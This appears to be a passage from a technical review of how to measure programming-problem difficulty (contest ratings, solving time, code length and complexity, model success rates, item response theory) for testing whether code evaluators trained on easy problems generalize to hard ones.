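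Ratings also depend on what contestants have learned. Zheng and colleagues give an example from AtCoder. Given two strings of zeros and ones, each up to a million characters long, contestants must find the smallest number of characters to change in the longer string so that the shorter one appears inside it. Comparing the strings at every position takes far too long, but the fast Fourier transform can count the mismatches at all positions in one pass. A contestant who knows this technique needs little further insight, while someone who has never seen it will probably fail, however good they are at reasoning.

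Many of the problems that Zheng and colleagues call knowledge-heavy require long pieces of standard code, which contestants often prepare in advance. It is hard for people to write a long program without mistakes during a contest, and this raises the problem's rating. Zheng and colleagues observe that language models write such code much more easily than people do.

Topics are unevenly spread over the rating scale. Zheng and colleagues had medallists from programming olympiads label 584 problems by topic. Problems that need a segment tree, a data structure for answering questions about ranges of a list, had an average rating of 2629. Dynamic programming problems, which are solved by building on stored answers to smaller cases, averaged 2431. Problems that mainly require handling many separate cases averaged 1713, and "ad hoc" problems, which fit no standard method, averaged 1578. An evaluator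 trained on low-rated problems will therefore have had little training on segment trees. If it does badly on high-rated problems, the cause may be this lack of training rather than the difficulty of the problems. Comparing low-rated and high-rated problems within one topic would help to separate the two explanations.

The rating scale can drift over time because it measures contestants only against each other. If contestants as a group become more skilled, an average contestant keeps the same rating but can solve more problems, so the same problem would get a lower rating than it did ten years ago. Undeclared help from AI would have a similar effect. Ratings are therefore more reliable for comparing problems from the same period.

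### Easy2Hard-Bench: new ratings from contest records

Ding and colleagues estimated the difficulty of 7,663 Codeforces problems from submission records and contestants' rating histories. They used the official ratings only as a check, partly because those ratings come in discrete steps. They calculated difficulty with Glicko-2, an extension of Elo that tracks how uncertain each rating is and how fast a player's skill is changing. They treated each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem, with a failed program counting as a win for the problem.

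For a problem with rating μ and a contestant with rating μⱼ, the problem's expected score is

E = 1 / (1 + exp(−g(φⱼ)(μ − μⱼ))), where g(φⱼ) = 1 / √(1 + 3φⱼ²/π²).

The ratings are in units of about 174 Codeforces points, and φⱼ is the uncertainty of the contestant's rating. With no uncertainty, g is 1, the formula is the same as Elo's, and a contestant rated 400 points above the problem has a 91% chance of solving it. If that contestant's rating is uncertain by 200 points, the chance falls to 87%, because their true rating may be lower.

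After a contest, the problem's rating changes by

φ′² × Σ g(φⱼ)(sⱼ − Eⱼ),

where φ′ is the updated uncertainty of the problem's own rating, and sⱼ is 1 if the contestant failed and 0 if they succeeded. A failure by someone 400 points above the problem contributes about ten times as much as a failure by someone 400 points below it, because the formula had already expected the weaker contestant to fail. Results from newcomers with uncertain ratings count for less.

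Ding and colleagues rescaled the results to run from 0 to 1, and they print four sample problems:

| Task | Difficulty | Share of problems that are easier |
|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest multiple of k greater than n | 0.062 ± 0.122 | 9.7% |
| Find the longest piece of text that occurs at least twice in a string | 0.204 ± 0.025 | 29.1% |
| Find all table sizes that contain exactly x squares | 0.435 ± 0.025 | 69.8% |
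| Find the cheapest way to connect all points of a graph whose link costs follow a bitwise rule | 0.583 ± 0.122 | 89.6% |

The two middle problems happen to lie close to the 30th and 70th percentiles, the cut-offs that Hase and colleagues used for continuous measures. With those cut-offs, "easy" would mean a difficulty below about 0.2 and "hard" above about 0.44. The uncertainty of 0.025 is small compared with the gap between those two values. It is much larger for the easiest and hardest samples, probably because a result that nearly everyone could have predicted gives little information about the exact rating. These problems can safely be classed as easy or hard, but their order within each group is unreliable. A plot of an evaluator's accuracy against difficulty would therefore be imprecise at both ends.

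Submission records omit people who read a problem and give up without submitting, and Glicko-2 can't correct for this. If 16 of the 24 experts who failed problem B never submitted a program, the records would show 76 successes among 84 people, and the fitted rating would be about 1810 instead of 2000. Repeated submissions raise the problem's rating if each one counts as a separate game, because a contestant who fails twice before succeeding gives the problem two wins and one loss.

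Ding and colleagues kept only problems with at least one accepted Python program and at least one test shown in full on the website. Python is slow, so the first condition probably removed some of the hardest problems, where even a good method barely meets the time limit. They built each problem's test set from these fully visible tests, which leaves out the long inputs that catch slow programs. A researcher who labelled programs with these tests might accept more wrong ones on hard problems, where finding a fast enough method is often the main difficulty.

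Ding and colleagues also tested how training difficulty affects performance at other difficulties, using school mathematics contests, simpler arithmetic word problems and chess puzzles instead of the Codeforces problems. For each set, they sorted the training problems into seven bands by difficulty and fine-tuned a separate model on each band. They then tested all seven models over the whole range of difficulty and subtracted the score of a model trained on the same number of randomly chosen problems.

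Models generally did best on problems about as hard as those they had trained on. On the two mathematics sets, GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse after training on the harder bands than after training on a random mixture. A small chess model improved on a wider range of difficulties. Ding and colleagues conclude that easy-to-hard generalization with ordinary fine-tuning gets worse as problems get harder.

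This result is less encouraging than those of Hase and colleagues, but the baseline is stricter. A model trained only on easy problems can improve a great deal on hard ones and still score below one trained on a random mixture that includes some hard problems. The training sets were also small, with about 120 arithmetic problems or 370 contest problems in each band. All of these models wrote answers rather than evaluating them, so the experiment doesn't show whether an evaluator's skill depends as much on the difficulty of its training problems.

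### LiveCodeBench Pro: rating tiers and rated models

LiveCodeBench Pro divides problems by rating alone. Problems rated 2000 or below are easy, those above 3000 are hard, and those in between are medium. The 584 problems in the 2025 paper come from Codeforces, the International Collegiate Programming Contest for university teams, and the International Olympiad in Informatics for school students.

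"Easy" is relative to very strong contestants. Zheng and colleagues say that a world-class contestant can typically solve an easy problem in about 15 minutes. In their figures, a mid-ranked human contestant is rated between 1006 and 1334. A contestant rated 1334 has about a 2% chance of solving a problem rated 2000. If "easy" should mean that ordinary programmers could check a solution, the cut-off should be much lower.

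Zheng and colleagues also gave each language model a rating by comparing its results with those of human contestants. The table shows six of these models, each with one program per problem and no external tools. The last column shows how often, according to the Elo formula, a person with the same rating would solve a problem rated exactly 2000.

| Model | Rating | Easy | Medium | Hard | Same-rated person, problem rated 2000 |
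|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini-high | 2116 | 83.1% | 53.5% | 0% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1992 | 70.4% | 25.4% | 0% | 49% |
| o3-mini | 1777 | 77.5% | 16.9% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 1442 | 56.3% | 9.9% | 0% | 3.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1334 | 47.9% | 12.7% | 0% | 2.1% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1006 | 28.2% | 5.6% | 0% | 0.3% |

All the easy and medium percentages are multiples of 1/71, so each tier apparently had 71 problems. With 71 problems, a percentage near 50% has a standard error of about six points. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved five fewer easy problems than o3-mini.

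The results don't follow the formula that defines the ratings. Every medium problem has a rating above 2000, so the last column should be an upper limit for the medium column, but the three weaker models exceed it. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 9 of the 71 medium problems, while a person with its rating would be expected to solve at most one or two. GPT-4.1 mini solved 4, while a person with that model's rating would most likely solve none. These gaps are too large to be due to chance, although errors in the ratings of individual problems could account for part of them.

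A model's success seems to fall more slowly than a person's as problem ratings rise. The weaker models failed many easy problems, which kept their own ratings low, but solved some medium ones far above those ratings. This fits with an earlier, approximate analysis of GPT-4o-mini's performance on Codewars exercises. Barbero Jiménez attributed only 46.6% of that performance to task difficulty, and the rest to solutions leaked into the training data and to the programming language.

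Differences between topics may explain much of the pattern, since some of a model's best topics are among those that people find hardest. Zheng and colleagues found that people perform fairly evenly across topics while models vary widely. The best model, o4-mini-high, performed above the level of a human grandmaster on combinatorics, segment trees and dynamic programming, all topics with average problem ratings above 2400. Its rating fell to around 1500 on interactive problems, in which the program must exchange messages with the judging system. Most models were below 1500 on game theory, greedy and ad hoc problems, all topics with much lower average problem ratings.

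Codeforces ratings are a weaker measure of difficulty for an evaluator built from a language model, because a hard set chosen by rating would include many problems whose standard methods the model knows well, and the easy set would include puzzles it often fails to solve. An evaluator could then appear to generalize from easy to hard even though the hard set was only slightly harder for the underlying model.

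None of the 20 models solved any problem in the hard tier, and Zheng and colleagues found that models still struggled there when allowed several attempts. If there are no correct programs to choose from, best-of-N would measure the generator's limits rather than the evaluator's skill. These results are from the first half of 2025, and much stronger models have appeared since. The useful range of ratings rises as generators improve, and it also depends on the tools allowed. Zheng and colleagues cite reports that o4-mini-high reaches ratings above 2700 with a terminal and web search, about 600 points more than they measured without those tools.

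### Solving time

The time people take to solve a problem also measures its difficulty. Unlike a rating, it doesn't require a contest, so researchers can also apply it to ordinary software work. Contest records mainly give it as either the median time among everyone who solved the problem or the average of the few fastest times.

The median solving time has the same weakness as the solve rate, because it leaves out people who never solve the problem. If five specialists solve a very hard problem in 40 minutes each, its median is lower than that of a moderate problem that a thousand people solve in about an hour. The fastest times are also biased by contest size. With more contestants, someone is more likely to be exceptionally quick, so a problem from a popular contest tends to look easier than an identical one from a small contest. Contest clocks also count from the start of the contest.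 If someone submits one solution after 10 minutes and the next after 35, the second took 25 minutes only if they worked on the problems in that order.

A language model can estimate solving time instead. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) needed such estimates to study how people use Codex, OpenAI's coding agent (not the older model of the same name). They asked a small model, GPT-5 mini, how many minutes of hands-on work an experienced person would need for each request without AI. To check the method, they applied it to 1,000 randomly chosen Codeforces problems.

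The estimates correlated at 0.69 with the problems' Codeforces difficulty scores and at 0.65 with the average of the five fastest solving times. They were generally longer than those times. Johnston and colleagues think this is partly because the fastest solvers are mostly competitive programmers, not typical experienced workers. A constant overestimate wouldn't matter for an easy-to-hard test, which depends only on how the problems rank by difficulty.

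A correlation of 0.69 is good enough to tell simple problems from complicated ones in general, as Johnston and colleagues claim, but it leaves a lot of disagreement about individual problems. If a researcher labeled the top 30% of problems as hard, once by estimated time and once by rating, only about 63% of the problems in one hard set would also be in the other, assuming the two measures follow a joint normal distribution. The agreement would be lower within a narrow band of ratings, because much of the correlation comes from the contrast between very easy and very hard problems.

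The estimates also depend partly on GPT-5 mini, which may have seen old Codeforces problems during training, perhaps along with their ratings or comments on their difficulty. If so, the check on Codeforces would overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar tasks. A useful further test would compare the estimates with people's recorded solving times on new problems outside any contest.

### Ratings in tests of evaluators

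The studies by Ding and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues measure how well models solve problems. *HoarePrompt* (Bouras, Dai and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing evaluators. In that study, language models judged 645 programs without running them. People had submitted the programs to Codeforces contests in the first half of 2024, and 322 of them were wrong. The sample includes wrong programs that people submitted just before a correct one, because those were likely to contain subtle mistakes.

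The judgements were only moderately better than guessing. Bouras and colleagues report balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on correct programs and the accuracy on wrong ones, so guessing scores 50%. Qwen2.5-72B, an openly available model from Alibaba, reached 59.3% when told to think step by step. Their own method, which first has the model describe in words what the variables can contain at key points in the program, raised this to 62.9%.

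Bouras and colleagues prompted existing models without training them on labelled programs, so their 59.3% result could serve as the untrained baseline in an easy-to-hard test. None of these three studies trained an evaluator on low-rated problems and tested it on high-rated ones.

Codeforces has most of what an experiment on evaluator generalization needs, including a rating for each problem, verdicts from thorough hidden tests, and many correct and wrong programs. Using human submissions would also avoid the shortage of correct programs that arises when a model writes the candidates for hard problems. But the evaluator would then be judging human mistakes, which may differ from a model's.

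The test set would have to be larger than that of Bouras and colleagues. If they divided their 645 programs equally into three rating bands, an accuracy of about 63% would have a standard error of more than three percentage points in each band. Two bands would have to differ by about nine points for the difference to be clearly distinguishable from chance. That is a large difference for an evaluator whose overall accuracy, 62.9%, is only about 13 points above random guessing.

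## Solution length and code complexity

Solution length can be measured from one correct program, whereas ratings, solve rates and solving times all require records of people attempting the problem. Counting the program's lines or tokens (the short pieces into which a language model divides text) takes a fraction of a second. The measure also works for problems never used in a contest, including ordinary software tasks and problems invented by a model.

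### Counting lines, branches and symbols

A line count treats every line alike, while cyclomatic complexity counts decisions. It starts at 1 and adds 1 for each point where a program can take more than one path. Here is the loop program for the largest-sum problem again, with its faulty starting values corrected to minus infinity:

```python
numbers = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
first = second = float('-inf')
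for x in numbers:                # +1
    if x > first:                # +1
        first, second = x, first
    elif x > second:             # +1
        second = x
print(first + second)
```

The three marked lines give a complexity of 4. The program that sorts the list has no branches, so its complexity is 1. Some tools also count the small loop inside the line that reads the input, which would add 1 to both scores.

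Halstead difficulty is based on the symbols in a program. Operators are the parts that do something, such as +, `if` or `print`, and operands are the names and values they act on. The formula is

D = (n₁ / 2) × (N₂ / n₂),

where n₁ is the number of different operators, n₂ the number of different operands, and N₂ the total number of times operands appear. The value rises when a program uses many kinds of operation or returns repeatedly to the same few variables. The corrected loop has 12 different operators and 5 different operands that appear 20 times in all, so D = 6 × 4 = 24. The sorting program has 10 operators and 4 operands that appear 8 times, so D = 5 × 2 = 10. These counts ignore punctuation, and tools that treat it differently give other values.

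Both programs correctly solve the same problem, but the loop has 8 lines and the sorting program has 3. The loop also has four times the cyclomatic complexity and more than twice the Halstead difficulty. In *AdaptiveLLM*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) object that complexity measures in general can differ between correct solutions to the same problem, including cognitive complexity and the maintainability index, which researchers have also used. They add that some problems have no standard solution to measure.

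### A short program that is hard to find

In the game of Nim, two players take turns removing stones from several piles. A player may take any number of stones from one pile, and whoever takes the last stone wins. Given the pile sizes, print which player wins with perfect play. This program is correct:

```python
piles = [int(x) for x in input().split()]
total = 0
for pile in piles:
    total ^= pile
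print("first" if total else "second")
```

The symbol ^ compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. The first player wins unless the final total is zero. As in the subtraction game from APPS, the hard part is finding the rule. The program has 5 lines, a cyclomatic complexity of 3 and a Halstead difficulty of about 8.6, so it scores as easier on all three measures than the corrected loop for the largest sum.

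Suppose a program has to simulate a cash machine with ten commands, each of which can fail in one way. One loop, ten tests for the command and ten for the errors give a cyclomatic complexity of 22, and the program probably needs more than 50 lines, but a patient beginner could write it. Similarly, some contest problems require long but standard code.

Solution length may be a better measure of how much work it takes to check a program than of how hard the problem is to solve, which it measures poorly. Someone who knows the rule for Nim can check the five-line program quickly, while the cash machine program has about twenty places where a mistake could occur.

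These measures also don't capture difficulty that comes from the time limit. If the largest-sum problem allowed at most 200 numbers instead of 200,000, a program that adds up every pair would be fast enough. The problem would be easier, but the reference solution could stay the same. Input limits seem to matter a great deal in practice. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, Tabib and Deedar (2025) trained a classifier to predict whether LeetCode labels a problem easy, medium or hard. It was right for 86% of problems without using solution code, and the maximum input size and the acceptance rate were among its most influential inputs. The acceptance rate comes from records of human submissions, so input limits alone would presumably predict the labels less accurately.

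### The effect of language and author

Sun, Gheyi and Assunção (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence*, collected human-written programs in three languages for the same contest problems. Over a sample of 500 problems, the average program had 35 lines in Python, 49 in C++ and 110 in Java. If a dataset has Java reference solutions for some problems and Python ones for others, splitting it by solution length would partly split it by language.

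Length also depends on the author. Some write compactly, while others paste the same prepared functions into every program, needed or not, which may explain part of the Java average. A single reference solution is therefore an unreliable basis for a difficulty measure. The median length of many accepted programs in one language, with comments and uncalled functions removed, would be better, but for many problems outside contests only one solution exists.

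### How well length tracks difficulty

The complexity measures can disagree even about whole datasets. Bouras and colleagues compared their set of Codeforces submissions, called CoCoClaNeL, with APPS and with LiveCodeBench, a benchmark that collects recent contest problems. Bouras and colleagues report these averages per program:

| Dataset | Lines | Cyclomatic complexity | Halstead difficulty | Halstead volume |
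|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCoClaNeL | 25.1 | 7.77 | 28.8 | 1,063 |
| APPS | 24.0 | 7.63 | 34.1 | 1,104 |
| LiveCodeBench | 10.0 | 4.18 | 21.8 | 416 |

Halstead volume is the total number of symbols in a program multiplied by the base-2 logarithm of the number of different symbols. CoCoClaNeL solutions have slightly more lines and slightly higher cyclomatic complexity than APPS solutions, but APPS solutions have higher Halstead volume and 18% higher Halstead difficulty.

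Bouras and colleagues give LiveCodeBench's average problem description a length of 42, compared with 1,416 for APPS and 2,157 for CoCoClaNeL. A contest problem hardly fits into 42 characters, or even 42 words, so the LiveCodeBench averages may not describe its full contest problems. Half of CoCoClaNeL's programs are wrong, so it isn't a set of reference solutions. Its problems have an average Codeforces rating of only 1206, which shows that fairly easy problems can produce programs as long and as branched as those in APPS, which includes olympiad problems.

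Sun, Gheyi and Assunção measured the rank correlation between program length and difficulty level across individual problems. The levels run from A to G and are derived from the contest sites' own ratings. The correlation was between 0.36 and 0.42, depending on the language and on whether the programs were correct. Suppose a researcher classified the 30% of problems with the longest programs as hard. If the two measures follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of about 0.4, slightly less than half of those problems would also be among the hardest 30% by rating, and about one in seven would be among the easiest 30%. A random choice would put 30% in each group.

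The same study also tested whether length affects judgements about code. Sun, Gheyi and Assunção gave OpenAI's o4-mini two programs for one problem and asked whether they always produce the same output. One program was correct and the other was either correct or wrong, so the task resembles evaluating a program against a reference solution. The model accepted 83% of correct programs as equivalent on the easiest problems and 54% on the hardest. It also accepted 5.5% of wrong programs on the easiest problems and 33% on the hardest, so its balanced accuracy fell from about 89% to 60%.

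The model also accepted wrong programs more often when the two programs were long. But when a regression on 2,969 pairs controlled for difficulty, language and the similarity between the programs, length had no significant effect (p = 0.35). On this evidence, difficulty rather than length made the model's judgements worse.

However, the regression estimated a single effect of length for correct and wrong programs, although it allowed the effect of difficulty to differ between them. In the raw results, length mattered mainly for wrong programs. Combining all pairs in one estimate could make such an effect too small to detect, so the regression doesn't rule out that length by itself makes wrong programs harder to reject.

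*Too long; didn't solve* (2026) found that models generally fail more often on mathematics problems with longer reference solutions. But when the task is to compare programs, harder comparisons can contain shorter programs, as they do in Aletheia, a test set for code evaluators.

### When an evaluator uses length as a cue

A split by length creates a problem for evaluators that a split by rating creates to a lesser degree. Suppose an evaluator's score for a program is

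r = s + 0.1 × L,

where s depends on real signs of correctness and L is the number of lines. On problems with short solutions, wrong programs often leave out a special case. Say that a typical correct program has 20 lines and a typical wrong one 15, and that the correct one leads by 1 point on s. The total lead is 1.5 points, which gives an 82% chance of preferring the correct program under the formula that Zhu and colleagues use for training.

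On problems with long solutions, wrong programs might instead be tangled and overlong, with 80 lines against 60 for the correct ones. The correct program still scores 1 point higher on s but 2 points lower on length, so the chance of preferring it falls to 27%. The evaluator then appears to have failed to generalize to hard problems, even though it recognises correctness exactly as well as before. If the correct programs had 80 lines and the wrong ones 60, the chance would rise to 95%, and the evaluator would appear to generalize extremely well, again because of the difference in length.

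Code length affects the judgments of language models that are prompted to evaluate code but not trained for it. In *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025) took 200 correct and 200 wrong Python programs from AtCoder's beginner contests and inserted functions that the programs never call. This makes a program longer without changing its output. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted 80% of the original correct programs and 37% of the original wrong ones. Adding eight unused functions raised those rates to 89% and 53%.

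The extra code mainly made the model more lenient. Its balanced accuracy fell only from 71.6% to 68.0%. Padding might do little harm to best-of-N selection if every candidate had the same padding. It is more harmful when candidates differ in length, because a long wrong program gains an advantage over a short correct one.

Moon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of length from that of meaningless content. Adding a single unused function had no consistent effect across models. In Python, it lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate for correct programs by 7 percentage points but raised Gemini's by 2. Another experiment suggests that longer text alone may affect a model's judgments. When they replaced variable names with random letters, Gemini became more lenient as the names grew longer, although the number of lines and branches stayed the same.

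Mentioning length in a judge's instructions can change its judgement. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) left pairs of programs unchanged and added cues to the judge's instructions, including one about verbosity. These cues often improved accuracy when they favoured the correct program and severely reduced it when they favoured the wrong one.

Both studies used prompted models, while easy-to-hard tests concern trained evaluators. A trained evaluator's overall accuracy doesn't show whether it relies on length. CodeScaler, the evaluator Zhu and colleagues trained, gave the correct program the higher score in 87.9% of random pairs of one correct and one wrong program. If the two programs could come from different problems, an evaluator would be more accurate if it favoured programs that look like answers to easy problems, as short programs often do. Only comparing programs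 for the same problem can rule this out.

None of these studies trained an evaluator on problems with short solutions and tested it on problems with long ones. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of methods for improving generated code, found a similar gap in work on code quality. Length affects measures of readability and maintainability, but the review found no code study that controls for length when using a model's judgement of those qualities as the reward.

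### Matching candidates on length

Research on mathematics shows one way to control for length. *ResearchMath-14K* (2026) compares the difficulty of five problem sets whose statements differ in length. To remove that difference, it groups the problems into bands 25 tokens wide and matches the sets band by band. Each matched set has 86 problems and a median statement length of 100 tokens.

To test an evaluator, the experimenter should match candidate programs by length within each problem. The experimenter removes comments and unused functions, then pairs each correct program with a wrong one of nearly the same length. A 10% limit on the difference in length would work better than a fixed limit such as 25 tokens, which is a much larger share of a short program than of a long one. The result is the share of pairs in which the evaluator gives the correct program the higher score.

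Suppose an evaluator trained on short solutions is right on 80% of unmatched pairs for short-solution problems and 60% for long-solution ones. If matching changes these figures to 74% and 72%, length caused most of the original 20-point gap. If it changes them to 74% and 58%, something other than length makes the long-solution problems harder for the evaluator. With 86 pairs in a group, an accuracy of 72% has a standard error of about five points, so a useful test needs several hundred pairs from many problems.

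Matching programs by length also changes which wrong programs remain. It removes fragments and bloated failures, and a wrong program that is as long as a correct one is more likely to be a near miss. Accuracy may therefore fall after matching even for an evaluator that ignores length. The change in the accuracy gap between the two groups is more informative than the fall in either group.

A simpler check is to run best-of-N twice, once with a rule that always picks the longest candidate and once with a rule that always picks the shortest. If either rule comes close to the evaluator's strict accuracy, the evaluator may have learned little more than length. Researchers can also try to remove the length cue during training. *Beyond Passing Tests* describes ODIN, a method that gives a reward model a separate output for length and then discards that output.

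When problems have both difficulty ratings and solutions, the experimenter can vary difficulty and length separately. The evaluator is trained on low-rated problems with short solutions, then tested separately on low-rated problems with long solutions and high-rated problems with short solutions. Failure on only the first test would suggest that length is the cause, and failure on only the second would suggest that difficulty is. Because length and rating correlate at only about 0.4, a large contest archive should contain enough problems for both tests.

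## Difficulty measured from models' own results

A researcher with a set of tests can measure a problem's difficulty by having language models attempt it. This requires no contest records and no reference solution. It also measures difficulty for models rather than people, which may suit an evaluator built from a language model. But the ranking of problems by difficulty depends on which models made the attempts.

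### One generator's success rate

*LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) measured a model's success rate on each mathematics problem as the share of its sampled answers that were correct. The study sampled 50 answers per problem from small models, but only five from the more expensive GPT-OSS-20B, an openly available OpenAI model.

Five attempts give a very rough estimate of a generator's success rate on a problem. If the true rate is 30% on each of 1,000 problems, about 168 problems will by chance have no correct program among five, and about 163 will have three or more. A researcher who called the first group hard and the second easy would be separating equally difficult problems by luck. With 50 attempts, the standard error falls from about 20 percentage points to 6.5.

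Extra attempts help less when the generator almost never succeeds. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, a small programming model from Alibaba, solved only 14% of LiveCodeBench problems within five attempts, so the other 86% all have a measured solve rate of zero. GPT-OSS-20B solved 79% at its highest reasoning effort. Its solve rates can separate many of the problems that the small model never solves, but more of the easy ones will tie at 100%.

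The wording of a problem also affects how difficult it is for models. In *TaskEval*, Tambon, Nikanjam and colleagues (2024) wrote 18 prompts for each of a set of short Python tasks and gave them to five models. On a task that asked for a database query, all five models succeeded with the original prompt, which included an example that nearly gave away the answer. Without that example, most attempts failed, and the task's estimated difficulty was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1.

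Another task was to check that a list is in ascending order and has no "more than 1 duplicate of the same number". All five models failed it. They did much better when the prompt said that no number may appear "more than twice", and the estimated difficulty over all the prompts was only 0.17. Human developers rated the second task slightly harder than the first, at 4 out of 6 compared with 3.

### Loss and description length

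A model's loss on a question is low when it gives the correct answer a high probability. Hase and colleagues used a related measure, minimum description length, which is how much training a model needs before it answers a question confidently. They trained copies of a model on 5, 20, 80, 340 and 900 examples and averaged the probability that the copies gave to the correct answer. They did this with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and took the mean. For one model, a question with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.9, 0.95 and 0.95 would average 0.84 and count as easy. A question with 0.25, 0.25, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6 would average 0.36 and count as harder.

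Measuring difficulty by a model's loss on the reference answer suits multiple-choice questions, which have one correct answer. A programming problem has many correct programs, and a model may give the reference solution a low probability only because its style is unusual. The total loss also grows with the length of the program. Hase and colleagues left this measure out even for arithmetic word problems, because it is only valid for a model that is reasonably good at the task and the small models' loss was extremely high. Hard contest problems would probably have the same problem.

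### The length of the reasoning trace

*Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) notes that reasoning models often write a longer trace of intermediate steps before answering harder problems. Cheng and colleagues used trace length to measure the difficulty of code problems, running DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B ten times on each problem and taking the median. These medians averaged about 7,800 for simple Python functions, 24,600 for LeetCode problems and 40,900 for contest problems, while the average length of the final answers grew only from about 2,000 to 3,200.

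Trace length followed human difficulty less closely for individual problems. Cheng and colleagues divided the contest problems into easy and hard, once by trace length and once by Codeforces rating, and the two methods disagreed on 57 problems. For the LeetCode problems, they used acceptance rate instead of Codeforces rating, and the methods disagreed on 88 problems. Of these, 77 were hard by acceptance rate but had short traces.

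Cheng and colleagues argue that trace length is a closer measure of difficulty for models. As evidence, they report that about 75% of the LeetCode problems that another model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, had solved had traces of below-average length, while many were harder than average for people. But a few very long traces can raise the average enough to leave most problems below it, whether or not a model solves them. A comparison with the problems that the model failed would be more convincing. Both models also belong to the Qwen family, so their agreement is weak evidence about other models.

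On school mathematics contests, however, Lugoloobi and colleagues found that the length of GPT-OSS-20B's traces followed human difficulty but not the model's own success. It wrote long traces for problems that people find hard even when it solved them reliably. In *Performative Thinking?* (2025), trace length matched difficulty to some extent on problems similar to the training data, but not on problems with a different structure. A short trace may therefore mean only that the problem resembles the training data.

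*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) proposes a stricter measure, the shortest opening part of a trace from which the model can already give the correct answer. This excludes padding after that point, but it gives no value for problems the model never solves. Cheng and colleagues also lost hard problems, because they excluded any whose trace exceeded 16,384 tokens.

### Item response theory

Item response theory combines the results of many models. Its simplest version, the Rasch model, gives each model one ability and each problem one difficulty:

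P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(ability − difficulty))).

When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. A model whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. In this invented table, 1 means that a model solved the problem:

| Model | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
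| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |

Fitting the model means finding abilities and difficulties whose predicted totals match the actual ones. Only differences between the numbers matter, so the average can be set to zero. A first guess might be an ability of 1 for A, 0 for B and C, and −1 for D, with difficulties of −1, 0, 0 and 1 for the four problems. The formula then gives A chances of 0.88, 0.73, 0.73 and 0.50, which add up to 2.84 instead of 3. Replacing every 1 with 1.3 gives 0.93, 0.79, 0.79 and 0.50, which add up to about 3. The other totals now match too, so the difficulties are about −1.3, 0, 0 and 1.3.

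This is the Elo formula used for contest ratings, in different units. One Rasch unit is about 174 Codeforces points, so problem 4 would be rated about 450 points above problem 1. But contestants already have ratings when they enter a contest, while item response theory usually has to estimate abilities and difficulties together.

When every model attempts every problem, the Rasch model ranks problems in the same order as a count of successes. It is more useful when some results are missing. Suppose only A and B attempt a fifth problem and only A solves it. Half of the attempts succeeded, as with problem 2, but the fifth problem's difficulty is about 0.65 instead of 0 because A and B are stronger than the average model.

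The ranking also depends on the mix of models. C solved the hardest problem and failed the easiest, yet the Rasch model gives it the same ability as B. Adding two fine-tuned copies of C with identical results would count that model family three times and change the ranking, even though the problems stay the same. Problem 3 would become the easiest, with four successes from six models, problem 2 would become the hardest, with two, and problems 1 and 4 would tie.

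### Seven measures and high recovery

Hase and colleagues used seven measures of difficulty. Six were based on people or on the text of the question: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length and number of reasoning steps. The seventh was description length. The measures often differed on which questions were hard, but by nearly every measure models did worse on harder questions, so each apparently captured some real part of difficulty.

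In the main experiment, Llama-2-70B, a Meta language model, saw eight or ten solved examples in its prompt and then answered hard questions. The examples were either easy or hard. The table gives the Supervision Gap Recovered, which is 1 when easy examples help as much as hard ones:

| Questions | Measure of difficulty | Gap recovered | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science | Grade | 0.96 | 0.86 to 1.06 |
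| School science | Expert rating | 0.98 | 0.62 to 1.34 |
| School science | Type of thinking | 1.00 | 0.80 to 1.20 |
| High-school and college science | Education level | 0.97 | 0.38 to 1.56 |
| General-knowledge puzzles | Reasoning steps | 0.72 | −0.21 to 1.65 |
| Arithmetic word problems | Reasoning steps | 0.79 | 0.19 to 1.39 |

All six estimates lie between 0.7 and 1, and Hase and colleagues also report high values when they split the questions by text length or description length. But only the first interval is narrow, and the one for general-knowledge puzzles includes both no recovery and complete recovery. The evidence for robust transfer is much stronger for school science than for the two sets that require multi-step reasoning, which are closer to programming.

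The benefit also shrank as the training questions got easier relative to the test questions. On college science, eighth-grade examples gave 74% of the benefit of training on college questions, and third-grade examples still gave 57%.

Hase and colleagues also tested the effect of labelling errors, assuming that hard questions are mislabelled twice as often as easy ones. Once 10% of the easy questions and 20% of the hard questions were mislabelled, models trained on easy questions did better on hard ones than models trained on hard questions did.

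### Ten bins ranked by thousands of models

Kordi and colleagues reached a less hopeful conclusion using difficulties estimated entirely from models' results. They collected results for six sets of questions from a public leaderboard, covering 4,354 to 5,870 models per set, and fitted the Rasch model to each set. They then sorted the questions into ten equal-sized bins.

They also tried versions of item response theory that allow for lucky guesses or for a ceiling on every model's success, but these gave strange results. The version with the most parameters placed questions that no model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale, because a low ceiling could explain the failures without high difficulty.

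The Rasch rankings barely changed when Kordi and colleagues used a random quarter of the models, with rank correlations of at least 0.998. This shows that they had enough models, but not that the models were varied enough. A random quarter of a leaderboard contains roughly the same mix of model families as the whole, so any bias from that mix would remain.

Most correlations with human measures were below 0.3. The correlation with the number of reasoning steps was 0.49 for arithmetic problems but −0.08 for competition mathematics. Kordi and colleagues used only the hardest of the five levels of that mathematics set, which narrows the range of human difficulty and may partly explain the low figure.

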